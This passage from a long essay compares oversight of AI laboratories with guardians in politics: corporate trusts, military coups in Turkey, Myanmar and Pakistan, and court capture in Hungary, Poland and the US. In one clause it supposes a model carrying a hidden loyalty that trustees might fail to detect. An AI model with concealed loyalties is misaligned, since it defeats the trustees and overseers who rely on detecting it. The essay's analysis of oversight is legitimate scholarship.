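Defenders of these structures point to harms that fall on people other than the owners. When it announced its trust, Anthropic argued that customers and suppliers can bargain over how AI affects them, while the general public cannot. A trustee who owns no shares gains nothing from an early release. The trust also lets directors vote for delay without fearing that investors will vote them out.

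Defenders can also point to the record of companies owned by foundations. In a 2018 study of Danish companies, Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, changed chief executives less often and survived longer than others. This is some evidence that bodies without owners do not necessarily decay. It is weaker evidence that they restrain a dangerous chief executive, since rarely replacing the chief executive could reflect either patience or neglect.

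On this view, even the founders' votes and the override are useful. A trust that nobody could correct would itself be the top overseer, and its five trustees could install a board of their choice at one of the most powerful companies in the world. Letting founders and staff act together against the trust limits the damage that bad trustees could do. The founders' majority also prevents a hostile buyer from collecting enough shares to take over.

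Critics reply that a safeguard against bad trustees also works against good ones. A trust would need to act when it disagreed with the founders, which is also when they would want to overrule it. The company has other influence over the trustees too, since it selected the first ones, advises on their successors, controls much of what they learn and can sue them. None of these powers is sinister on its own, and the founders may be as public-spirited as they believe. But Frazier calls the selection of five people for such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and relying on the seven founders is the same kind of gamble.

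Critics also doubt that the people in these seats will want to act. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its recent members include Bernanke and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who joined in January 2026, according to Anthropic. They have long experience of institutions, and their reputations would give weight to a public protest. It is much less certain that they could recognise a hidden loyalty in a model, or that they would risk a crisis like OpenAI's over a danger they could not prove.

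OpenAI's crisis is the strongest evidence on the critics' side, and it suggests a remedy that does not depend on the trustees' courage. OpenAI's directors lost partly because employees and investors did not know why they had acted. If trustees published in advance what would make them remove a director, such as the company hiding a test result from them, they would find it easier to win support for a removal, and a chief executive would find it harder to portray it as a coup. This would not work at Anthropic without a clear public account of the trust's powers. loops has asked the company to publish both agreements, arguing similarly that the public should know who controls increasingly capable models.

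## What happens when the guardian commands the armed force?

OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman but could not make the staff accept the dismissal. By contrast, an army in most countries has no legal authority over the government but can remove it if soldiers follow their commanders.

A country needs armed forces strong enough to protect it from its enemies, but forces that strong could also take it over, as the political scientist Peter Feaver (2025) explains in *Right or Wrong?*. Kohn (1997), in *An Essay on Civilian Control of the Military*, counts this among the oldest problems of government and thinks republics and democracies are especially exposed to it. Dictators are exposed too. Coups accounted for more than two-thirds of unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to McMahon and Slantchev (2015) in *The Guardianship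 Dilemma*.

### Paying soldiers to stay loyal

Economists have treated the dilemma as a problem of pay. In rough terms, soldiers stay loyal if

k × F > G

where F is the value of the pay the government promises them in future, k is the chance they think it will keep the promise, and G is what they expect to gain from a coup. A government can raise F by offering more or lower G by keeping the army small. But if k is zero, no promise is large enough.

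Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, modelled a government that knows a stronger army could later turn on it. As McMahon and Slantchev summarise the result, a government cannot credibly promise enough pay to a full-sized army if its citizens are too divided over public spending. It therefore builds a smaller army, which prevents a coup but leaves the country less well defended. McMahon and Slantchev object that the model cannot explain real coups because no coup happens in it.

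Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, do explain them. In their model a rich elite builds an army to hold down the poor majority, but democracy arrives anyway. The new government has no use for an army built for repression and will disband it at the first opportunity. The soldiers know this, so promises of future pay are worth nothing to them, and the government has to buy their loyalty all at once. The payment to each soldier must be at least

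β/(1 − β) × γ × (m − a)

Here γ is the chance that a coup would succeed, m is a soldier's pay per period under military rule, a is what an ex-soldier would live on in a democracy, and β is the weight a soldier gives the next period relative to this one.

Suppose m is 3, a is 1, β is 0.8 and a coup has an even chance of success. The government must then pay each soldier 4 to prevent it. But a military regime that taxed as heavily as it could and spent everything on the soldiers could pay them only 3, so no government could pay 4. The coup goes ahead, although it damages the economy and a believable promise would have prevented it. If the chance of success were only a quarter, the government would have to pay each soldier 2, which it could afford.

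An elite that will still need its soldiers next year can keep the same army loyal for 1.6 per period, even if a coup would have a 50% chance of success, because the soldiers expect the pay to continue. A foreign enemy can likewise make a democracy safer in this model, because soldiers expect the country to keep needing them. Inequality makes a democracy less safe, because soldiers are less willing to become ordinary citizens when those citizens are poorer.

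McMahon and Slantchev doubt that the promise is so hard to keep. A government cannot disband an army overnight, so the threat of a coup should give it a reason to keep paying its soldiers. The strength of this objection depends on how long soldiers can still stage a coup, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume in their basic model that a new democracy needs only one period to reform the army.

McMahon and Slantchev's own model includes a fact the dilemma omits, that a general who overthrows the government then has to face its enemies. Suppose a loyal general has a position worth 0.5 to him if the country survives. A coup has an 80 per cent chance of success, which would give him a position worth 1 if the country survives, but attempting it reduces his payoff by 0.1 whatever happens. If the army has a 90 per cent chance of beating the enemy, the coup is worth 0.72 − 0.1 = 0.62 to him and loyalty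 is worth 0.45. If that chance is 30 per cent, the coup is worth 0.14 and loyalty 0.15, so he stays loyal.

On this account the danger comes from a general who knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the threat will build a strong army, and a general who knows the threat is small can safely use that army against the ruler. The heads of AI laboratories have a similar advantage, since they usually know more than outsiders about how close their rivals are, and exaggerating a rival's progress would strengthen a laboratory's case for more freedom.

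### Turkey's guardians of the Republic

Pay may explain why officers want power, but they usually give other reasons for taking it. Turkey's officers claimed a legal duty. A 1935 law on the army's internal service required the armed forces to protect and preserve the Turkish Republic. Article 35 of the 1961 law that replaced it used similar words but referred to the Republic as defined by the constitution. Officers saw themselves as heirs of Kemal Atatürk, the general who founded the Republic, and as defenders of its secular character.

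The commanders removed elected governments four times in 37 years.

| Year | What the commanders did | What they secured |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Overthrew Adnan Menderes, the prime minister, whom the new regime hanged | Senate seats for life for the coup's leaders, and a National Security Council where commanders advised ministers |
| 1971 | Threatened to take over unless a stronger government replaced Süleyman Demirel's, and he resigned | Limits on civil liberties and a stronger council |
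| 1980 | Dissolved parliament and ruled for three years | A new constitution, the presidency for General Kenan Evren, and legal immunity for the coup's leaders |
| 1997 | Pressed a list of measures against political Islam on the prime minister, Necmettin Erbakan, through the council, and he resigned within months | Most of what they wanted, without taking office |

Article 35 set out a duty but did not specify who would decide that the Republic was in danger or what the army could do about it, and the commanders decided both. By 1997 they hardly needed to threaten force, because the 1982 constitution required ministers to give priority to the council's decisions, which made its advice nearly binding.

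The coups had defenders. Menderes had given a committee of his own deputies judicial powers to investigate the opposition. Thousands of people died in political violence before the 1980 coup, and many Turks welcomed the army's intervention. The officers also held elections and returned to barracks after each takeover. This is a problem for the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, which assumes that a military dictatorship lasts forever, because they list the regimes that followed the first three interventions among their examples. Turkish officers did not need to stay in office to keep their rewards. A pension fund for officers, set up in 1961, grew into one of the country's largest industrial groups.

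Civilians began to take these powers away in 2001, when Turkey wanted to join the European Union. A constitutional amendment gave civilians a majority on the council and made its decisions advisory. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party, which had Islamist roots, won power in 2002 and went further. A civilian took over the council's secretariat in 2004. When the army published a warning in 2007 about the party's choice of president, the government called an early election and won it easily. Parliament rewrote Article 35 in 2013 so that the army's duty was to defend the country against foreign threats.

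Elected politicians and their voters were the first to gain. Turkish prosecutors then charged hundreds of officers with plotting coups. In the largest of these cases, some files supposedly written in 2003 contained traces of software that did not exist until years later. Many people blamed police and court officials who followed Fethullah Gülen, a preacher then allied with the government. The convictions opened the officers' posts to others, and courts overturned the verdicts only after Erdoğan and Gülen had fallen out.

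In July 2016 part of the army attempted a coup. The government blamed Gülen's followers, though he denied it. *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin, 2021) recounts how Erdoğan used the failed attempt to purge the army and public service, arrest opponents and shut down media organisations. In 2017 voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that abolished the office of prime minister and gave its powers to the president. Turkey had removed a guardian who abused his position, but by then the courts and the press were too weak to restrain the leader he had once watched.

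### Myanmar and Pakistan

Myanmar's army wrote its guardianship into the 2008 constitution, which makes the armed forces mainly responsible for safeguarding it. The commander-in-chief appoints a quarter of the members of parliament and chooses the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs. Amending the main provisions requires the votes of more than three-quarters of all members. Voters can fill at most 498 of the 664 seats, which is exactly three-quarters, so no such amendment can pass without at least one soldier's vote.

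The reserved seats formally gave the army only a power to block, which in an ordinary institution would limit the harm it could do. In 2020 Aung San Suu Kyi's party tried to reduce the army's share of seats, and the soldiers in parliament voted it down. That November the party won another large election victory. The army alleged fraud, and on 1 February 2021 it arrested her and the president. The army-nominated vice-president became acting president, declared an emergency and handed power to the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. The veto had protected the army's privileges, but it could not protect him, and he was due to retire that July.

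The coup started a civil war in which the army lost control of large parts of the country. The army dissolved Aung San Suu Kyi's party, then held elections in stages in December 2025 and January 2026, with no voting in many areas outside its control. The party allied with the army won most of the contested seats, and the new parliament made Min Aung Hlaing president. A veto over an AI laboratory would be similarly unsafe if the body holding it could also seize the laboratory's computers.

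Pakistan's officers had no such constitutional role. They swear an oath to uphold the constitution and keep out of politics, yet generals seized power in 1958, 1977 and 1999. The oath did little because nobody could enforce it against the person who commanded the troops.

In November 2025 Pakistan's army gained power lawfully, through the Twenty-seventh Amendment, which parliament passed within a week. The amendment created a Chief of Defence Forces above all three services and gave the post to whoever heads the army, who was then Field Marshal Asim Munir. A field marshal now keeps the rank for life, has lifelong immunity from criminal prosecution, and can lose the rank only by a two-thirds vote of parliament, whereas a simple majority of the lower house can dismiss the prime minister. The amendment also moved constitutional cases from the Supreme Court to a new court, and two Supreme Court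 judges resigned in protest.

The government said that modern war required a unified command, and Pakistan had fought India six months earlier. A unified command may well fight better, but it also leaves no air force or navy outside the army chief's control that might refuse to join a coup.

### Setting rival forces against each other

Many rulers build that possibility into their security services. They set up presidential guards, militarised police or militias that report to them separately from the army, so that the armed forces check one another and no one commander controls all the armed men near the capital. Political scientists call this counterbalancing.

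De Bruin gathered data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. Coups succeeded less often against rulers who counterbalanced the military with rival forces. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, also examined why, using case studies of sixteen attempts, twelve of which failed according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. One explanation is that officers in separate forces seldom meet, so they find it harder to plot together. De Bruin found more evidence for another explanation, that rival forces have a reason to resist. Members of a presidential guard expect a military government to disband it, so they defend the ruler to save their jobs.

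This fits the harsh assumption that every guardian is selfish, because it doesn't require the guards to be loyal to the law. It also means the guards defend a tyrant as readily as an elected president.

Counterbalancing did not reduce the number of coup attempts, however, and the risk of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. Officers resent a rival that takes their money and status. When De Bruin separated the types of force, new militias and intelligence services raised the risk, while new presidential guards and militarised police showed no clear effect. Guards can still cause trouble, as in Ghana, where the army overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in 1966 after he built up a presidential guard.

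De Bruin could not rule out that the connection runs the other way, since rulers who already fear a coup are the most likely to create a new force. Even if new forces do provoke attempts, they could still make rulers safer by making those attempts less likely to succeed. Nearly half of all attempts succeed. If a rival force cut that share from 50 to 30 per cent, to take invented figures, attempts would have to become two-thirds more common before the ruler's overall risk of being overthrown in a coup rose.

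The public may fare worse than the ruler, because a coup that meets armed resistance can become a war. In the Dominican Republic, the army removed the president in 1963 without bloodshed, but an attempted coup in 1965 led to civil war. De Bruin found that few coup attempts escalate this far, but that armed counterweights make escalation more likely. The people checking a laboratory chief would normally have only votes, keys and passwords, so a deadlock between them would probably cause delay and expense rather than deaths.

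### Where civilians stayed in control

Saideman's *Democracy and Coups* includes a reader's question about why soldiers in rich democracies, who earn far less than the people at the top, do not simply take the money.

Costa Rica, which had one coup between 1891 and 1948, dealt with this risk by disbanding its army in 1949. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast its stable democracy with Guatemala and El Salvador, where armies that the elite had built to repress the poor took power for themselves. But Costa Rica still needed protection, and when armed exiles invaded from Nicaragua in 1955, it turned to the Organization of American States for help. This worked because the organization had little interest in ruling the country.

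India kept a large army. It and Pakistan inherited parts of the same British colonial force in 1947, so training and traditions don't explain the later difference between them. The political scientist Steven Wilkinson argued in *Army and Nation* (2015) that Indian leaders took precautions early. They abolished the post of commander-in-chief in 1955 and put the heads of the army, navy and air force on an equal footing. They also broadened recruitment and built up police forces outside the army's command. Pakistan received about a third of the old army but a much smaller share of the revenue, and most of its soldiers came from one province.

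India's strong governing party helped too, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the precautions. Pakistan is also a problem for the idea that a dangerous enemy keeps an army loyal, because its army has ruled for decades despite the serious threat from India. McMahon and Slantchev's model can fit this case if Pakistan's generals know more than its politicians about how serious the threat is, but that is a guess about what each group privately believes.

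De Bruin's account of the United States puts the most weight on what officers believe. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, an interview from November 2020, she said that the American military had internalised the norm against interfering directly in politics. Feaver, looking back on thirty years of American experience, also emphasises norms and trust. This view is close to Glaucon's answer in the *Republic*, that good guardians need no guard, but it does not depend on any one commander's character. An officer who planned a coup would have to expect colleagues to refuse to join. The expectation of refusal can also restrain a civilian who gives unlawful orders, since many South Korean soldiers were slow to carry out a president's martial-law orders in 2024.

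### When guardianship turned into rule

Armies that took power often had a share of it already. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, a student project, found that military influence in government predicted coups better than any other factor, and mattered more than six times as much in the statistical tests as the next one. A coup in the past five years added about 10 percentage points to a country's predicted risk. This doesn't prove that military influence causes coups, since a weak state may be prone to both. But the order of events in Turkey and Myanmar is consistent with a causal link. Turkey's commanders sat on the National Security Council before they used it to remove Erbakan, and Myanmar's held three ministries and a quarter of parliament before the 2021 coup.

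Acemoglu and colleagues cite the political scientist Eric Nordlinger, who concluded in 1977 that most coups were at least partly about defending or advancing the military's own interests. Officers who believe that they embody the Republic may mistake a cut in their budget or a limit on their autonomy for an attack on the state.

Officers find it easier to hand back power when they know that nobody will punish them. Turkey's generals wrote their own immunity into the constitution before they left office in 1983, which probably shortened their rule. The clause protected them until voters repealed it in 2010. Evren went on trial in 2012, more than thirty years after his coup, and died in 2015 before his conviction became final.

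## How are courts and watchdogs captured by those they are meant to check?

A constitutional court can annul a law or forbid a minister to act, but it has no army and relies on other people to appoint its judges and obey its rulings. Around 1930, two jurists argued over whether such a court could guard a constitution.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt wanted the president of the Weimar Republic to guard the constitution. In *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931), he argued that judges apply rules clear enough to settle a case. In his view, no such rule exists when people disagree about what the constitution means, so whoever settles the dispute is making law, and judges who did this would be unelected politicians. The whole people elected the president for seven years, which Schmitt thought would let him stand above the parties as a neutral power.

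Hans Kelsen, who had helped draft Austria's 1920 constitution and design its constitutional court, replied the same year in *Who Ought to Be the Guardian of the Constitution?* Every judgment involves some choice, he wrote, so judges and legislators differ only in degree. He argued that the president was not neutral either, since parties fought over his election and he governed by emergency decree. As guardian, the president would decide whether his own decrees were lawful, while a court at least took no part in governing. But Kelsen accepted that vague words such as "justice" gave judges too much power, and he wanted constitutions to avoid them.

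Neither Schmitt's president nor Kelsen's court did well in practice. Schmitt defended in court the 1932 decree by which the national government took over Prussia. President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor in January 1933 and signed away civil liberties four weeks later, and Schmitt joined the Nazi party that spring. In Austria, conservatives attacked the constitutional court over its rulings on remarriage. In 1930 the government ended the judges' life terms and gained control of most appointments, and Kelsen, one of the judges, left for Germany. He had a good argument against relying on the president, as Schmitt proposed, but his own court showed how easily a government could replace the judges meant to check it.

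### How Hungary and Poland took over their courts

A watchdog is *captured* when it comes to serve those it was set up to check. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in April 2010 with about 53 per cent of the vote, so it could amend the constitution without other parties' votes. In Poland, the Law and Justice party (PiS) won just over half the seats in October 2015, so it could pass ordinary laws but not amend the constitution.

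The capture of Hungary's Constitutional Court began with appointments. Parliament elected the judges by a two-thirds vote, from names proposed by a committee in which each party had one member, so a government normally needed some opposition support. In July 2010 Fidesz changed the committee to reflect each party's share of seats. It could then nominate and elect judges by itself.

In Poland the lower house, the Sejm, elects the 15 members of the Constitutional Tribunal for nine-year terms, and the president swears them in. Just before the 2015 election, the outgoing Sejm elected five judges, two of them to seats that would fall vacant only after the new Sejm had met. President Andrzej Duda, who came from the Law and Justice party (PiS), refused to swear in any of the five. On 2 December the new Sejm elected five judges of its own, and Duda swore in four of them overnight. The next day the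 tribunal ruled that three of the earlier judges had been lawfully elected, which left three seats with two claimants each.

A government can also add seats. Hungary enlarged its court from 11 judges to 15 in 2011, so a party that had chosen four of the 11 could reach a majority of eight by filling the new seats. Fidesz also lengthened judges' terms from nine years to twelve, and by April 2013 judges it had chosen held eight seats. Poland's constitution fixes the number at 15, so PiS depended on the disputed seats. It had eight judges by early 2017, three of them in those seats.

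Governments limited what courts could decide while the courts still had independent judges. In October 2010 Hungary's constitutional court struck down a 98 per cent tax on severance pay that applied to money people had already received. Within weeks parliament barred the court from reviewing most tax and budget laws. Poland instead changed its constitutional tribunal's procedures. A law of December 2015 required 13 judges for a full bench, but the tribunal recognised only 12, so it could not hear major cases without admitting the three disputed judges. The law also required a two-thirds majority and made the tribunal take cases in order of arrival, so any challenge to new legislation would have gone to the back of the queue.

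The tribunal's 12 judges struck that law down on 9 March 2016. Rulings take effect in Poland when the government prints them in the official journal, and the prime minister, Beata Szydło, declined to print this one. Orbán could overrule his court instead of ignoring it. In March 2013 Hungary's parliament wrote into the constitution several measures that the judges had annulled, cancelled the legal force of their rulings from before 2012, and forbade them to review the content of constitutional amendments.

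A government that controls a watchdog can use it against rivals. In April 2021 the Polish tribunal ruled that the ombudsman, Adam Bodnar, a persistent critic of the government, could not stay in office while parliament had yet to agree on a successor. In December 2017, four months before a Hungarian election, the State Audit Office, headed by a former Fidesz member of parliament, penalised the opposition party Jobbik by more than 600 million forints (about €2 million) over its campaign finances.

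Most of these moves would also work against a safety committee at an AI laboratory. A laboratory head who could not abolish the committee might add members, narrow its remit, raise its quorum or leave its findings unread.

### Abusive judicial review

The legal scholars David Landau and Rosalind Dixon named the last stage of capture in their 2020 article *Abusive Judicial Review*. The term refers to rulings in which judges intentionally damage the minimum core of electoral democracy. In the weak form, a court upholds an undemocratic law or decree made by someone else. In the strong form, the court itself removes a restraint on those in power.

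Bolivia is an example of the strong form of capture. Its constitution limited presidents to two terms in a row, and in February 2016 voters narrowly rejected a proposal to let Evo Morales stand again. In November 2017 the constitutional tribunal ruled that the limit violated his human rights, and he stood again. In Venezuela, the opposition won the legislature in December 2015, and the outgoing majority hurriedly appointed 13 judges to the 32-member supreme court. The court declared the new legislature in contempt, and in March 2017 it announced that it would exercise the legislature's powers itself. It partly reversed that decision a few days later.

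A ruler might prefer a captured court to no court because a judgment looks like law. Foreign governments and local officials find it harder to condemn a ruling than a decree, and the ruling's supporters can point to judges who disagreed with the government on smaller matters. The appearance of law also makes the abuse hard to identify. Landau and Dixon's definition depends on intent, which judges do not admit to, and a court may sincerely rule badly. The effect on democracy is easier to observe, so their test works best where a ruling clearly helps incumbents stay in office.

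These cases also show that the earlier calculation rests on an assumption. A custodian with only the power to block cannot make abuse more likely if it can block only the chief. Suppose a legislature would stop half of a chief's abuses, cutting the chance of abuse from 0.10 to 0.05. If a captured court blocks the legislature, the chance returns to 0.10, and the country would have been safer without the court. A veto over the chief is safer if it doesn't extend to anyone else who checks the chief.

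### Repair in Hungary

Orbán lost power in April 2026 after 16 years. Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz member, led the Tisza party to a two-thirds majority and demanded that the heads of the main public bodies resign. President Tamás Sulyok, whose post is largely ceremonial, refused and asked the Constitutional Court to protect him. Seven of its 15 judges withdrew from the case in June, which left too few to hear it. The court's president, Péter Polt, was an ally of Orbán and a former chief prosecutor. According to Glavcom, a Ukrainian news site citing Bloomberg, he had prepared a draft ruling in Sulyok's favour, which provoked the withdrawals. Orbán's majority had already barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments.

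On 13 July parliament adopted an amendment that ended Sulyok's term on the ground that he had lost public trust. It also set an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed Polt. The amendment limited members of parliament to 12 years and barred anyone who had served that long from the court. The bar removed Csaba Hende, a judge who had been a Fidesz member of parliament for about 20 years, as taz's *Verfassungsreform in Ungarn* explains. Sulyok sharply criticised the amendment but signed it.

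In late July, parliament elected the law professor Pál Sonnevend to Hende's seat with 138 of 199 votes, days after Tisza had named him. ČT24's *Maďarský parlament schválil nového ústavního soudce* reports Amnesty International's complaint that one party had chosen a judge without consulting anyone, as under Orbán. In September Magyar announced five more candidates, and the responsible committee backed only those five, according to HírTv's *Toroczkai László* (2026), a report hostile to Magyar's party. With Sonnevend, they would fill six of the 15 seats.

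Orbán calls the removals arbitrary rule. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, calls them perilous but necessary. The case for necessity is strong because, without an amendment, voters who had rejected Orbán would have lived for years under judges he had chosen, several of them on twelve-year terms.

But Orbán also acted through a lawful two-thirds majority, and he also used age limits. In 2012 his government lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which removed more than 200 of them. A rule that also binds the new government, such as one requiring opposition votes to nominate a judge, would distinguish repairing the courts from capturing them again. Magyar had the votes to pass such a rule in July, but the September nominations went ahead without one. Fidesz refused to nominate anybody because it regards the removals as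 unconstitutional, so a rule requiring its consent might have left the seats empty.

### Repair in Poland

Donald Tusk's coalition took office in Poland in December 2023 without the three-fifths majority needed to override a presidential veto. It refused to recognise the Constitutional Tribunal, and from March 2024 it stopped printing the tribunal's rulings, as Szydło had done. Parliament passed the coalition's bills to reform the tribunal in September 2024, but that autumn Duda sent them to the tribunal itself for review. The government also left seats empty as PiS judges retired.

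Tusk's government, unlike Szydło's, could defend this by citing rulings from outside courts. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2021 that a bench including one of the disputed judges was not a lawful court, and in December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice found that the tribunal did not meet the standard of an independent court. A government that refuses to obey a court can at least show that it isn't judging its own case if an outside court has reached the same conclusion first.

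On 13 March 2026 the Sejm elected six judges to Poland's Constitutional Tribunal. According to Do Rzeczy's *Ślubowanie nowo wybranych sędziów TK* (2026), the governing parties had in effect chosen all six. President Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS had backed, swore in only two. Infostart's *Alkotmányos káosz fenyeget Lengyelországban* (2026) explains that the tribunal had nine PiS-era judges and needed 11 for a full bench, so those two were just enough for it to decide major cases with the old majority intact.

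The other four took their oath in the Sejm on 9 April. The government argued that President Nawrocki's role was ceremonial and that he was claiming a veto the constitution did not give him. His office replied that taking the oath before the speaker amounts to renouncing the post (Anews, *Poland heads for constitutional crisis as gov’t bypasses president on judge swearing-in*, 2026). The tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, let the first two start work but kept the four from hearing cases. A third judge took the oath before Nawrocki in July but said he would not hear cases for the time being, out of solidarity with the judges kept from hearing cases.

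In September the Sejm elected Maciej Berek, who had been a minister in Tusk's cabinet. Nawrocki refused to accept his oath as well, and Berek took it in the Sejm. UA.News' *Maciej Berek takes oath in Sejm without Karol Nawrocki* reports that the Venice Commission, an international advisory body of constitutional lawyers, had told the president to accept the oaths urgently and said that judges could otherwise take them in his absence. Nawrocki replied that the Polish constitution does not mention the opinions of foreign commissions.

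Hungary's new government used its predecessor's methods to repair its court within months, because nothing could stop it. Poland's government faced a hostile president, and almost three years after it took office the tribunal still had judges whom one side or the other did not recognise.

### American inspectors general

After Watergate, the US Congress created watchdogs called inspectors general to look for fraud and misconduct inside government departments. In 2020 President Donald Trump dismissed two inspectors general, saying he had lost confidence in them. Congress responded in 2022 with a law requiring 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal.

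On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without giving Congress notice. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general* reports that each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and that the dismissals included the inspectors at all but two cabinet departments. The departments then cut off the inspectors' access to their devices and buildings.

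Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it obvious that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that he could then have given notice and lawfully dismissed them 30 days later, so they had lost only a month in office, which was not the irreparable harm needed to justify reinstatement. By then Trump had nominated successors for several of the posts, including a former Republican congressman for the Department of Labor. Reyes also postponed the rest of the case until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the suit, *Storch v. Hegseth*, as ongoing in July 2026.

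The 2022 law made dismissal slower and more embarrassing, but a president could still dismiss inspectors who might investigate his officials. A rule that requires only 30 days' notice and reasons helps if Congress is willing to respond in that time, but party loyalty often makes it unwilling.

### Is an official whom nobody can dismiss a safer guardian?

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. A statute allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump alleged none of these. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected such commissioners.

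Chief Justice John Roberts's argument for the majority addresses the regress of oversight. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases under them and sues for penalties that can reach billions of dollars, but if the president cannot dismiss its members, no elected person answers for what they do. Roberts quoted James Madison's description of a "chain of dependence" that runs from the lowest officials up to the president, and from the president to the people. He added that an agency insulated from the president is not insulated from politics, because it tends to become more obedient to Congress. Caruso (2026), writing for an advocacy group in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, likewise describes the protected officials as having "no meaningful check on their power".

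This is Hurwicz's solution, with voters as the last guardian, and Hungary's experience is evidence for it. Polt and his colleagues had the secure terms that defenders of independence recommend. Because such terms protect whoever holds the post, they shielded a captured court from the voters who had voted out the party that captured it.

However, the argument overstates the freedom of independent commissioners. Presidents and senators chose them, courts could annul their decisions, Congress controlled their budget, and a president could still dismiss them for misconduct. Voters can check a president only once every four years, and they cannot vote out a president in a second term. They also need to know what officials have done, and inspectors general exist partly to find that out.

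In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the majority had given the president a power that even the English Crown lacked. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, was also uneasy. Congress had given these agencies powers to make rules and judge disputes partly because the president did not control them. The president now controls them, and Gorsuch doubted that Congress could easily take those powers back, since a president could veto the attempt.

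Roberts's argument is strong for the FTC, which gives orders to companies across the economy, but weaker for a watchdog that can only investigate and publish, because such a body has little power to abuse. The Court left some room for this view by noting that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may not count as executive power. It is unclear whether this would cover inspectors general, since they work inside departments that the president runs.

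The Court also left the Federal Reserve, the central bank, outside its ruling, and on the same day voted five to four to let Fed governor Lisa Cook keep her post while her case continued. Other bodies are less safe. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that the majority's wording was broad enough to call the job protections of ordinary federal employees into question. Those employees include the staff of the government's centre for testing AI models. In November 2026 a federal appeals court was considering removals from two more boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

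The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could still use other tools, such as quorums and supermajority votes. If a commission has five seats, one party may hold at most three, and four members must be present for it to act, a president who dismissed both opposition members would paralyse the commission instead of controlling it. That protects companies from a captured regulator but also lets a president who dislikes regulation stop it altogether.

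### What slowed capture

In a 2014 study of many countries, the political scientists James Melton and Tom Ginsburg compared the protections that constitutions promise judges with how independent the judges were in practice. Only the rules on selecting and removing judges made a difference, and they worked in combination. A constitution that protects judges from dismissal but lets one party choose them therefore lacks one of the two protections that made a difference.

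Dividing appointments among several bodies helps prevent capture if different parties control those bodies. After the Polish constitutional tribunal ended Bodnar's time as ombudsman in 2021, PiS could not install its own candidate because the opposition-held Senate had to agree. The post went to Marcin Wiącek, a lawyer acceptable to both sides. Seating Poland's constitutional judges also requires two institutions, the Sejm and the president, but PiS held both in 2015. In Colombia, the president, the supreme court and the highest administrative court each nominate candidates for three of the nine seats on the constitutional court. In 2010 that court voted seven to two to stop a referendum that could have given Álvaro Uribe, a popular president, a third term.

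Staggered terms delay a government's capture of a court. If 15 judges serve nine years each and their terms end at even intervals, a government fills 6 or 7 seats in four years, one or two short of a majority. PiS would have needed a second term to appoint a majority if it had not taken the three disputed seats. Orbán won four elections in a row, and no staggered schedule would have delayed a majority for that long. Staggered terms also make it slower for the next government to replace the judges on a captured court.

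Requiring a supermajority to appoint judges doesn't protect a court if one party can reach the threshold alone, as Fidesz did in Hungary with 53 per cent of the vote. In Germany, each house of parliament elects half the constitutional judges by a two-thirds vote, and the electoral system makes it very unlikely that one party could reach that threshold alone. In December 2024 Germany also wrote the number of judges and their twelve-year terms into the constitution, so that an ordinary majority could not capture the court as the governments of Poland and Hungary had. Supermajority rules can also cause deadlock. Spain needs three-fifths of parliament to renew the council that appoints senior judges, and the main parties left an expired council in place from 2018 to 2024.

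Outside courts have helped most when they acted before the judges had been replaced. Hungary's early retirement of judges took effect at the start of 2012, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it that November. By then the government had replaced most of the judges, and few returned to their old posts. In 2018 Poland lowered the retirement age at its Supreme Court, which threatened 27 of 72 judges. The EU court issued an emergency order within months, and Poland reversed the law and reinstated the judges. Poland also had a financial reason to comply, because the court can fine a member state that disobeys and Poland receives large EU subsidies.

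## How can divided powers check each other without a supreme authority?

A court that guards a constitution can come under the control of whoever appoints its judges. Many constitutions therefore put nobody at the top and make several bodies depend on one another's consent. *The 31st Annual McDonald Lecture in Constitutional Studies* (2022) credits Aristotle with establishing an early version of this idea, that mixing rule by one person, by the few and by the many might produce the most moderate government. Aristotle was balancing social classes, whereas Montesquieu and James Madison balanced government offices.

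In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu divided government into making laws, carrying them out and judging disputes, and argued that nobody is free where the same people do all three. He also distinguished the right to give orders from the right to annul other people's orders, which the Roman tribunes held. In his scheme, the king could annul laws but not write them.

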